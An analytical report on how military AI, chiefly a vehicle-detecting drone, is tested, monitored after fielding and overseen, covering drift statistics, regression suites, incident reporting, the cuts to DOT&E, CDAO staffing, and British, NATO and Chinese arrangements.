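The argument for accepting weaker evidence is strongest when soldiers are already dying for lack of the system. Troops at a base under drone attack this week cannot wait for a three-month trial. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Secretary Hegseth issued guidance meant to reform the lengthy approvals for weapons that shoot drones down.

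A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose a sound system would save five lives a month, and a further trial would take three months and certainly reveal any serious fault. Waiting then costs 15 lives if the system is sound. If it has a serious fault, fielding it now costs 30 lives a month until someone notices, which takes two months, or 60 lives in all. With a probability q that the fault exists, fielding now is better on average when

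(1 − q) × 15 > q × 60

which means when q is below 20 per cent. If monitoring reveals the fault within a week, the loss falls to about 7.5 lives, and fielding now is better up to a q of 67 per cent. The speed at which a unit can detect a fault and withdraw the system matters as much as the chance that the fault exists.

Restricting the system's use can be better than either unrestricted use or waiting. Suppose that use away from civilian traffic keeps 60 per cent of the benefit and a tenth of the harm, and that q is 30 per cent. Compared with waiting, unrestricted use loses 7.5 lives on average (0.7 × 15 − 0.3 × 60), while restricted use saves 4.5 (0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 6). The army can run the longer trial while the system is in restricted use.

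The inputs are guesses, and q is the hardest to estimate because the trial is meant to measure it. An official who wants the system will tend to choose a low value. Adding up lives also hides who bears the risk. The lives saved are mostly those of the army's own soldiers, while the victims of a faulty target-recognition system may be civilians. The law of war does not allow an army to attack civilians in order to save more soldiers elsewhere, so the calculation can help only in choosing among lawful options.

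The result is also different in peacetime. The Pentagon's strategy calls for weighing risks "as if we were at war", but in peacetime a three-month delay usually causes no battlefield deaths. The benefits of speed are then deterrence, practice and readiness for a war that may start without warning. These benefits are real, but units can get much of the practice by using a system only in exercises, where wrongly marking a harvester as a target does no harm.

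## Monitoring in service and retesting after updates

Once engineers have fixed the restarts, the army can field the drone, provided crews do not use it over farmland during the harvest. That decision is based on tests of one model, one camera and one kind of enemy, and any of these can change within months. The enemy may learn which nets hide a tank, sand may scratch the lens, or the unit may move to a coast where boat sheds look like armoured vehicles. These are all forms of drift, a change in incoming data or conditions that makes a fielded model less accurate. The developer may then retrain the model, and the version in use will no longer be the one that was approved.

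The Department of Defense manual on AI requires the programme manager to set criteria for retesting after fielding. Testers must support timely detection of drift, automatic alerts, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The manual gives no figures for any of this, so each programme has to choose its own.

### The routine

1. **Log inputs and outputs.** At five greyscale frames per second, each of 640 by 480 pixels, an hour of flight produces about 5.5 gigabytes. If the drone cannot store that much, it can keep every frame with a mark and a random 1 in 100 of the rest. The random frames are essential because the missed vehicles are among them. Each record also needs the model version, the camera's serial number and the crew's decision.
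2. **Watch for drift.** Software compares the brightness of the images, the detector's confidence scores and the number of marks with their usual ranges.
3. **Confirm a sample.** People establish what was really on the ground, using patrols, another sensor or a slow search of the video.
4. **Set alarm thresholds in advance.** A unit that waits for a bad month before deciding what counts as bad will find reasons to carry on.
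5. **Restrict or roll back.** The commander limits the drone to conditions where it still works, or engineers reinstall the previous version.
6. **Investigate.** Engineers look for the cause in the model, the camera, the crew's habits and the enemy's behaviour.
7. **Retest.** Testers check the remedy before the commander lifts the restriction.

Rollback helps only if an update caused the problem. Engineers can check this by running both versions on the same recent frames with confirmed answers. If the new version finds 80 of 100 vehicles and the old one finds 91, the update probably caused the problem. If the new version finds 80 and the old one 79, rolling back would not help, and the camera is the next thing to check. The old version must also still work with the rest of the drone, which may have a new camera driver by then, so engineers should test the old version whenever they change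 another part of the drone.

Congress is also interested in monitoring weapons more generally. A draft from a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee would extend a demonstration of near-real-time monitoring to at least three more weapon platforms and continue it until September 2028. The negotiated bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has a section with the same title. The section concerns modernisation and cyber hardening rather than model accuracy, but data links built for that purpose could also carry a detector's logs.

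### How long a decline can go unnoticed

Suppose the detector's recall was 0.90 at approval, and the army wants to notice if it falls to 0.80. Testers accept a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm (a one-sided 5 per cent level) and want an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real fall (80 per cent power). The number of confirmed targets they need is roughly

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) / (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69

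where 1.645 and 0.842 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5 and 80 per cent. At five confirmations a week, 69 targets take 14 weeks. If the drones fly over 50 armoured vehicles a week, the detector will meanwhile have missed about 70 that it would once have found.

The formula is an approximation, because misses come in whole numbers. Setting the alarm at 12 misses in 69 gives a false alarm 4 per cent of the time and detects the fall 75 per cent of the time. Setting it at 11 misses raises those figures to 8 and 84 per cent.

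A collapse in recall is much easier to notice than a slow decline. If recall falls to 0.60, testers can detect the drop in less than three weeks by checking 13 confirmed targets and raising an alarm at four misses. They can also keep a running score that rises by 6 for each miss and drops by 1 for each detection, but never below zero. If a cracked lens makes the detector miss everything, the score will reach an alarm level of 24 after at most four targets, within the first week. Testers can set the alarm level by simulating how often a healthy model would reach it by chance.

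All these figures depend on the confirmed targets being a fair sample of the vehicles present. If patrols visit only the places the detector marked, they will find only vehicles it detected, and recall will appear to be 100 per cent however many it missed.

### When the truth on the ground is scarce

A unit behind enemy lines may go weeks without confirmation of whether the system's outputs were correct. It then has to rely on proxy signals, which are easier to collect but can mislead.

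| Proxy signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness, contrast and blur | A worn lens or a change of season | Snow can change every image without reducing recall; a new net can reduce recall without changing the averages |
| Confidence scores | Unfamiliar images | A model can be confident and wrong |
| Marks per flight hour | A fall in recall | The enemy may have left |
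| Marks that crews reject | More false marks | Crews may have stopped checking, and they cannot reject a mark that never appeared |
| Disagreement with a second model | An error in one of the two | Both may miss the same vehicles |

Even a fairly good proxy mostly gives false alarms when real drift is rare. Suppose recall drops in 20 weeks out of 1,000, and the proxy raises an alarm in 80 per cent of those weeks and in 10 per cent of the others. It will give 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only about one alarm in seven is real. Such an alarm is a good reason to collect more confirmations, but not to ground the drones.

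The unit can also add confirmed targets by flying the drone past its own armoured vehicles. Twenty of these a week, in separate encounters, would raise the weekly total from five to 25, enough to reach 69 in three weeks. These flights would reveal a worn camera or a faulty update but not the effect of a new enemy net, so testers should keep the two sets of results separate. If the results are combined, successes on the 20 easy vehicles will hide misses among the five enemy targets.

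Analysts can also search a random sample of stored video without seeing the detector's marks. If they find 30 vehicles and the detector had marked 24 of them, its estimated recall is 80 per cent. Analysts and detector are both likely to overlook the best-hidden vehicles, which would make this estimate too high.

### Which changes reopen which tests

The manual lists new sensors, new data, new data feeds and new threats as reasons to measure performance again. It leaves open how much to repeat. For the drone, a programme might adopt these rules:

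| Change | Model | Systems integration | Human-systems integration | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Recalculate recall and false marks from stored scores | Check any software that acts on the scores | Short crew trial | Closer monitoring |
| Retrained model | Full test, including the independent dataset | Timing, compression and data exchange | Crew trial if the errors change in number or kind | A few missions, or more if the risk is high |
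| New sensor | Full test on images from that sensor | Full test | Crew trial if the picture looks different | Missions in the conditions the sensor is for |
| New mission | Full test against new requirements | New conditions and connections | Full trial | Full trial |

Changing just one number, the threshold, can affect the crew's work. Suppose engineers lower it from 0.5 to 0.4, which raises recall from 90 to 93 per cent and false marks from 2 to 4 per cent of civilian vehicles. On a road with 200 civilian vehicles, the crew would have to reject eight false marks instead of four. Any of the four changes may also require a new legal review.

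If the rules allow each update to lose one percentage point of recall without further testing, ten updates could lose ten points without triggering a retest. Testers should therefore compare each new version with the one officials approved, as well as with the previous version.

The House subcommittee's draft would require the Pentagon to write rules for the "rapid revalidation" of autonomous weapons and of AI that influences decisions on the use of force. A table like the one above would be a reasonable place to start, as long as rapid revalidation covers more than the model column.

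### Regression suites and how they wear out

An automated regression suite reruns earlier tests after each change. According to the manual, testers should automate functional, regression, performance and security testing as far as possible. The drone's suite could contain thousands of labelled images, several hundred simulated missions and faults to inject on the laboratory bench.

The time saved depends on how often the software changes. If repeating these tests by hand takes 90 working days and examining the suite's results takes four, each update saves 86 days. A suite that took 600 working days to build makes up that time at the seventh update, which comes after seven months if the developer delivers a version every month and after seven years if it delivers one a year. Crew trials take additional time because a computer cannot run them.

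After years of reuse, a good score on the suite may be weak evidence of how well the model performs. This can happen without any cheating, because developers look at the images the model got wrong and add similar ones to the training data, which is a sensible way to fix faults. Suppose the suite has 2,000 images of vehicles and the model misses 200 of them. If each update removes a fifth of the remaining misses, only 14 are left after 12 updates. Recall on the suite has then risen from 90 to 99.3 per cent, while recall on fresh images might have risen only to 91 per cent.

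Under the manual, model testing may include enlarging the independent test dataset over time, in a way that requirements and test plans should define. Adding new images to an overused suite would not solve the problem if testers reported only one combined score. If the model scored 91 per cent on 500 new images, the combined score would still be 97.6 per cent. Testers should report the score on the new images separately and treat the gap between the old and new scores, here about eight points, as a measure of how far the developer has fitted the model to the suite. They can keep the old images to check that past faults have not returned, and draw new ones from the drone's logs.

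### Updating every two weeks

The X-62A trials suggest how fast retesting may have to be. The aircraft made 21 flights in about ten months. On average, it flew every two weeks, with nearly 5,000 lines of software changed each time by Kohler's figures. Simulation practice, a gradual build-up of manoeuvres and safety pilots limited the danger from each change.

This was an experimental aircraft with specialist staff. A drone unit at war has no safety pilot on board, so it needs substitutes. One substitute is shadow running, in which the new model processes real video while the crew sees only the old model's marks. Testers then examine the frames on which the two models disagree. If the drone's processor can't run both models at once, engineers can replay the video on the ground.

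The unit can also install the new version on a few drones first. Suppose it has 40 drones, updates four of them, and makes 60 flights with those four in a week. A serious fault that occurs in 1 flight in 100 has a 45 per cent chance of appearing at least once in those flights, so a week without a serious fault is weak evidence that the version is sound. The main benefit is that the fault would occur 0.6 times on average, compared with six times if the unit had updated all 40.

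### From an incident to a new test

If a crew fires on a harvester that the detector marked as armour, a useful report would contain the model version, the video from before and after the mark, the confidence score, the weather, what the crew saw and did, and the result. If another crew notices such an error at the last moment and holds its fire, its report is just as informative about the detector.

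The unit's commander needs the report at once to decide whether to restrict the drone. The programme office needs it to warn other units, and the operational test agency needs it to design new tests. The developer needs the images to correct the fault, but testers can then no longer use them as independent data. When several similar incidents occur, testers can give the developer half of the images and reserve the rest to check the correction.

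The manual requires testers to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment, but it does not specify how a unit's report should reach them. No federal programme comprehensively monitors reports of AI incidents or vulnerabilities either, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley.

### The fiscal 2027 proposal

In May 2026 the House subcommittee proposed such a programme for the Pentagon. Section 1501 of its draft defines an incident as an event in which an AI system does one of four things:

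- causes unintended operational, safety or security harm;
- operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission limits;
- materially degrades performance in real or realistic conditions;
- operates in a way that could foreseeably have caused significant harm.

The last item covers near misses. The programme would also collect reports of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses that could affect a mission or that an attacker could exploit. A designated official would look for patterns in the reports. This could help with a fault like the one involving the harvesters, which 12 units might each see once and regard as bad luck. The official would also decide whether each case needs a local, programme-level or department-wide response. For programme-level and department-wide cases, the official could order retesting or restrict use. Department-wide cases would also need a written plan of correction.

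The draft has weaknesses from a tester's point of view. In department-wide cases, the official would have to confirm that units had implemented the corrections before they continued to use the system, but would not need proof that the corrections work. The official could accept a record that every drone has the new software, without a test on harvesters. The yearly reports to Congress, from 2027 to 2031, would give the number of incidents but need not include how much the military used each system. If incidents rise from 12 in 400 flights to 20 in 2,000, the rate has fallen from 3 per cent to 1, but the report could show only the increase.

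Reporting also depends on people's willingness to admit errors. The draft would protect soldiers, civilian staff and contractors who report in good faith from retaliation "on the basis of that report alone". Wiley's lawyers think this is less protection than contractors may hope for, and find it unclear who would have to report. They also expect some companies may hesitate to share unfinished models. That would be a loss, since early access is what testers most often lack.

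The programme had not become law by 8 December 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee released the negotiated text of the defence act. The committee's announcement did not mention the programme. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had both released versions that day and still had differences to settle. Contractors may face reporting rules under a separate security framework that Congress ordered in the fiscal 2026 act, which is to cover incident reporting, according to ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group).

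## Who does the testing: independent bodies, staff, ranges and tools

When an incident report arrives, such as one about a crew firing on a harvester, the developer wants to keep its contract and the programme manager wants to stay on schedule. The testers' job is to find out what went wrong. How far a commander can rely on their findings depends partly on who employs them, who pays them and what they may publish.

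### Who does what

| Function | Main US bodies | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Developer testing | The contractor's engineers | The company |
| Government developmental testing | Test organisations in each service, such as the Air Force Test Center | The service |
| Operational testing | Each service's operational test agency | The head of the service |
| Oversight of operational and live-fire testing | DOT&E | The Secretary of Defense and Congress |
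| Guidance and tools for AI | CDAO (now the Super Intelligence Office) and the developmental test office | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Audit | The Pentagon's inspector general; GAO | The Secretary and Congress; Congress |

The services run most tests themselves. DOT&E sets policy and oversees major programmes (Military Times, *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader*, 2025).

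Auditors check whether the other bodies do their jobs. The DoD Office of Inspector General, for example, evaluated CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy and concluded that effective governance required further action. It left CDAO's purchases of AI for a possible later evaluation. Auditors can recommend changes but not order them. In a letter published in August 2026, Democratic lawmakers Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross said the Pentagon had addressed none of the 13 recommendations in GAO's December 2025 audit of weapons testing (Senator Warren's office, 2026).

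### What makes a tester independent

Each service's operational test agency reports to the head of that service, who may want a weapon as much as the programme manager does. DOT&E provides a second check from outside the services. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun had failed in tests.

Even with full legal powers, DOT&E can do little without staff, and the Secretary of Defense, whose programmes it may criticise, proposes its budget. Section 904 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the Secretary to request enough money for DOT&E to fulfil its legal duties and to pay for outside analysts. The wording the lawmakers quote does not specify an amount.

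Testers need to collect their own data. If they depend on the contractor's records, they can analyse only what the contractor chose to record. For example, if a drone's logs leave out automatic restarts, a flight with three restarts looks normal.

**Right to publish.** Selective release can make honest test results misleading. Suppose testers examine 100 systems, and 60 pass and 40 fail. Officials withhold the reports on 30 of the failures and 6 of the passes. The public then sees 64 reports, 54 of them favourable, so a true pass rate of 60 per cent looks like 84 per cent.

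### The reorganisation of DOT&E

On 27 May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered DOT&E to drop all functions that were redundant or not required by law. DefenseScoop reported that under the order the office would keep 30 civilian posts, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. GAO reviewed the results in a report of 30 June 2026 and listed the authorised civilian posts by area.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
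|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of these rows | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The first column may not cover the whole office. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* gives the earlier total as 126 authorised civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The 37 posts missing from the column may have belonged to units that the reorganisation abolished. According to Military Times, one of these units handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, which makes it a likely place for work on AI. The June cut was 66 per cent if measured from 89 posts and 76 per cent if measured from 126.

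The recovery was uneven. By January 2026 the cyber group had regained nearly all its posts, but the land group, which would cover a system like the vehicle-detecting drone, had 5 of its original 19 posts.

The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Not all of the drop represents lost scrutiny, because some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post had risen to 3.8 by January 2026, from 3.0 before the staff cuts if the office had 89 posts then, or 2.1 if it had 126.

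Average workload does not measure whether staff have the right expertise. DOT&E's action officers, who follow individual programmes, told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes outside their field, or both. One gap in expertise was in electronic warfare, which matters to any drone that depends on a radio link. The office also lost its senior deputy directors, who ranked roughly with two-star generals. Someone of lower rank has a harder time telling a service's leaders that a test was inadequate.

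The order also showed that DOT&E controlled little of its own test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed the data under contract. When work on the contract stopped, action officers lost access to the central data store for about two months. GAO suggested that the Pentagon might need its own data store.

### Fast-track programmes

DOT&E oversees few of the programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and for equipment that the services want to field within a few years. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them, and by February 2026 its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110.

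The services also test the other 95, and DOT&E may have chosen the 15 riskiest, so this figure alone does not show that the rest were poorly tested. But action officers worried that the services could use the fast route to avoid operational and live-fire tests that the law requires for larger programmes. AI programmes are likely candidates for this route because they often produce new versions. GAO made no formal recommendations, but asked whether Congress should write oversight of middle-tier programmes into law.

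### The Pentagon's reasons and the evidence of harm

In the order, Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. The memorandum projected savings of more than $300 million a year. Warren and Norcross wrote in August 2026 that the Pentagon had still not produced an analysis to justify the cuts. Congress had also ordered a report on how the reorganisation affected testing. The report was due within 60 days of the 2026 appropriations act, but Congress had not received it by May.

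The Pentagon's better argument for the reorganisation is that test phases duplicate work. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for greatly reducing or even eliminating the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers would collect useful data earlier and repeat fewer trials, and GAO agrees that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. But combined testing needs people who can judge whether a contractor's data are good enough for an operational verdict, and a smaller office has fewer of them.

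GAO found a higher risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but it found no case where this had happened. Its evidence comes largely from action officers, who had seen colleagues dismissed and had reason to be critical. Still, the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because an office that examines fewer weapons will also document fewer faults.

### The end of public test reports

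On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. To read the reports, people now need a Common Access Card, the identity card of Pentagon staff and some contractors. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, relaying a Bloomberg story, attributes the decision to DOT&E's director, Amy Henninger.

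According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), a Pentagon official said that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from public weapons testing reports. The concern is reasonable. One report might mention that a radar overheats, another that its spare parts arrive late, and a third which units rely on it. A language model could compare thousands of such passages in an afternoon and find connections that a person might never make.

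Withholding the reports is a poor way to address the danger. Anyone who wanted the old reports had up to 25 years to copy them. In mid-August, POGO found many still available on the same website to anyone who knew the address, and it has republished them. Withholding would mainly protect future reports, and DOT&E can already put sensitive findings in a classified version.

Restricting the reports may also be unlawful. POGO cites one law that requires an unclassified version for Congress with no limits on distribution, and another that requires the Pentagon to post its reports to Congress on a public website. Congress can still read the reports, but other readers, including allied armies, researchers and small companies whose staff have no access card, lose the chance to learn from faults in other people's systems.

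### The capacity of CDAO

CDAO writes much of the guidance on testing AI, but it is not an independent judge, because its stated mission is to accelerate the adoption of AI, with "calculated risks". The office reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). Some analysts feared that this would bury its work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, disagreed in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), saying that the move lets the office act much more quickly.

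GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines how the Pentagon carries out its Responsible AI policy for making AI safe and trustworthy. CDAO officials told GAO that their Responsible AI Division was meant to build trust through assessment, test and evaluation, and monitoring. GAO found problems with staffing and collaboration and recommended action on both.

The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). *Pentagon Responsible AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news site's account of the GAO report, adds that CDAO was unlikely to fill the other seven while it restructured. By April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 Responsible AI plan were incomplete.

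The council that coordinates this work across the department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. During the gap, the Air Force had trouble finding out how other parts of the Pentagon governed their AI. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter that sets out who does what or how often it must meet. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

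Pentagon policy leaves most AI testing to the services and agencies, so the department's AI test staff numbers more than three people. Nine of the ten components GAO surveyed had set up AI oversight bodies or begun to. But each component reported on only one use of AI, so the results cannot be generalised to the whole department.

The total number of AI testers is hard to establish. In an earlier audit, GAO recommended that CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the Pentagon's AI workforce. The Pentagon planned to assign job codes by September 2026 but said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had given GAO no further information.

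### Section 1533

Congress has also put the head of CDAO in charge of a cross-functional team. Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), creates the team, which includes representatives from the services, the combatant commands, the Joint Staff and the research and engineering office.

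The team must write a standard framework for assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses or may buy. The framework must cover performance standards, documentation, test procedures, ethics and security, and match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. It must also specify when the Pentagon can rely on other federal agencies' assessments.

| Deadline | Required step |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Establish the team |
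| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Complete the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Finish assessing all major AI systems |
| 31 December 2030 | Disband the team, after naming a successor |

It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the first deadline. The law requires a briefing to Congress within 30 days of completing each of the first four steps, but it does not require a public announcement.

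The timetable leaves assessors little time at the end. CDAO officials counted 378 uses of AI across the Pentagon in February 2026. If only a tenth were major systems, assessors would have to examine about 38 in the seven months after the framework is due, or more than one a week. Programmes could start earlier by collecting the evidence that any framework is bound to require, such as data cards and test results broken down by condition.

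The definition of a major system is a greater weakness for weapons. It includes only systems with at least 500 users a year that also affect an important information system. An assistant that answers questions about leave could qualify because thousands use it, while a target-recognition model with 300 users would not, even if its errors could kill people. The team should therefore set a second threshold, based on the severity of possible harm, for assessments beyond those the law requires.

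### Tools, ranges, data and specialists

Programmes can share some resources that would be wasteful to build for each system. CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) supplies software for testing models. According to CDAO, the software is also meant to help testers reproduce and trace their results. The packages, many of them open source, focus on computer vision. One checks datasets for problems such as duplicates, another simulates blur and other sensor effects, and another runs adversarial attacks. A common interface lets testers apply the same tests to models from different suppliers.

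CDAO's list of test resources gives no price for JATIC, but a hypothetical example shows how sharing test software could save money. If 20 programmes each spent $500,000 on their own software, the total would be $10 million. A shared version that cost $3 million to build and $50,000 to adapt for each programme would total $4 million. But a scoring error in the shared version would affect all 20 programmes, so testers should score a sample of results with separate software.

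**Labelled data** are harder to share because a test set becomes less reliable with reuse. A central library could lend older images for development and keep newer ones for independent tests. Labelling is also slow. If two people each spend two minutes on each of 10,000 images, their combined time is 667 hours, or about 17 weeks of work for one full-time employee. Labellers of classified images also need security clearances.

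Limited access to **classified computing** can hold up testing even when the software exists. Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO its Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The reorganisation also reduced DOT&E's secure workspace, and testers who have to book a room before opening a file will examine fewer files.

**Ranges and simulators** are the most expensive items. The Pentagon's Test Resource Management Center oversees more than 20 major ranges and test facilities, and reviews whether the services budget enough for them. A range built for missiles has radars, cameras and empty land, but testing a vehicle detector also requires farms, villages, civilian traffic and enemy radio jamming. In its annual report, DOT&E asks for significant and sustained investment in ranges able to imitate threats that use AI and electronic warfare. It also accepts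 that live trials cannot cover every combat situation and that simulators must fill part of the gap.

**Specialist staff** take longer to obtain than equipment. Suppose each of the 378 uses of AI needed one model test a year, and each test took two specialists ten working days. The tests would take 7,560 person-days a year, or 34 full-time specialists working 220 days each. Testing a new version every quarter would take 137 specialists. These figures leave out integration, crews and field trials. Programmes can borrow some expertise, for example from the Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques Center of Excellence, whose statisticians help programme managers design tests.

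Published costs for AI testing are too scattered to total. The $10.6 million for oversight of fast-track programmes, if spread evenly across the 110 efforts, would come to about $96,000 each, which might pay for part of a year of one analyst's time but not for a serious field trial.

### Britain, NATO and China

Britain leaves more of the responsibility to each organisation. Its main directive on military AI is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Under the directive, organisations that develop and use AI must show that it is dependable. Each main branch of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how the branch applies the policy, and riskier uses need approval at a more senior level.

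This makes it easier to identify the person responsible than when different offices handle guidance, testing and approval. But the officer works for the organisation that wants the AI. Britain has no direct counterpart to DOT&E. The Defence Safety Authority regulates safety within the ministry, and the National Audit Office reports to Parliament on spending and performance. Neither has a standing duty to judge whether a new detector helps crews in realistic trials.

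Britain also depends more on one company for its ranges. QinetiQ runs many of them under an agreement that began in 2003. In 2025 the ministry extended the agreement for five years at £1.54 billion, or about £308 million a year, to cover all kinds of test, evaluation and training services. QinetiQ also sells military equipment, so the ministry has to keep the company's test work separate from its sales.

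Each NATO member tests and approves its own weapons, and the alliance has no central authority that tests them. National representatives on the alliance's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board, formed in 2022, work on responsible use and on a certification standard. In its revised AI strategy of July 2024, NATO calls for an alliance-wide network for testing AI that draws on the test centres of DIANA, its programme for new defence technology. Such a network could spare small countries the cost of their own laboratories if members accept each other's results.

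Countries could reuse some test results more safely than others. A model's score carries over if both countries install exactly the same parameter file and expect the same conditions. Results from a crew trial carry over less well, because the second country's soldiers may have different training and work in another language. The same limit applies to NATO, which bought a version of the Maven Smart System in 2025. American trials cannot show how a multinational headquarters will use it.

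China's formal testing sequence resembles the American one. Rules on military equipment testing that took effect in February 2022 set out performance tests, operational trials and assessment in service. The military that buys the equipment also runs the process. China publishes no regular account of failed tests comparable to DOT&E's annual reports, so outsiders cannot tell how often testers stop a weapon or how they handle a retrained model. Chinese experts agreed to the 22 model practices, which shows that they know the methods, but their agreement does not show how widely the Chinese military applies them.

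### Four ways to organise the work

| Design | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| A central AI test centre | Concentrates rare skills, tools and data | Long queues; little knowledge of each mission |
| Experts inside each service | Close to the users, ranges and real operations | Their superiors want the system |
| A civilian AI institute | Deep knowledge of commercial models, outside the military hierarchy | Little access to missions and classified data |
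| Accredited private testers | Capacity that can grow quickly | Paying customers may prefer lenient testers |

A central testing centre makes most sense for the model layer, where the same tools and skills serve many systems. It makes less sense for field trials, because its staff would have to learn how artillery crews, submarine crews and supply clerks work. The centre should not belong to an office with targets for rapid deployment, such as CDAO, which can write good software for testers but has a strong reason to want the models to pass.

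The services are better placed to test crews and missions, and they already own the ranges. But their experts need outside oversight because their careers depend on the service. DOT&E can provide that oversight without repeating every trial, if it has enough staff to choose which trials to examine closely.

Civilian institutes are most useful for testing general-purpose language models. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models before release, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation does similar work in the US government. Section 1533 provides for using other agencies' assessments, which could save the Pentagon from repeating such tests. But a civilian finding that a model resists prompt injection does not show that a brigade's staff will notice an invented enemy position in the model's summary.

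Private laboratories could handle the surges in demand that follow each new model. But if developers choose and pay them, a laboratory that fails too many models will lose business to one that fails fewer. The government can reduce the pressure to pass models by assigning the laboratory, paying it from a common fund and barring it from testing models by companies in which it has an interest.

The government can also check the laboratories by planting faults for them to find, as testers do with red teams. One check would not be enough for accreditation, because a laboratory that found 16 of 20 faults could have a true detection rate from about 56 to 94 per cent. The government would need its own experts to keep planting new faults.
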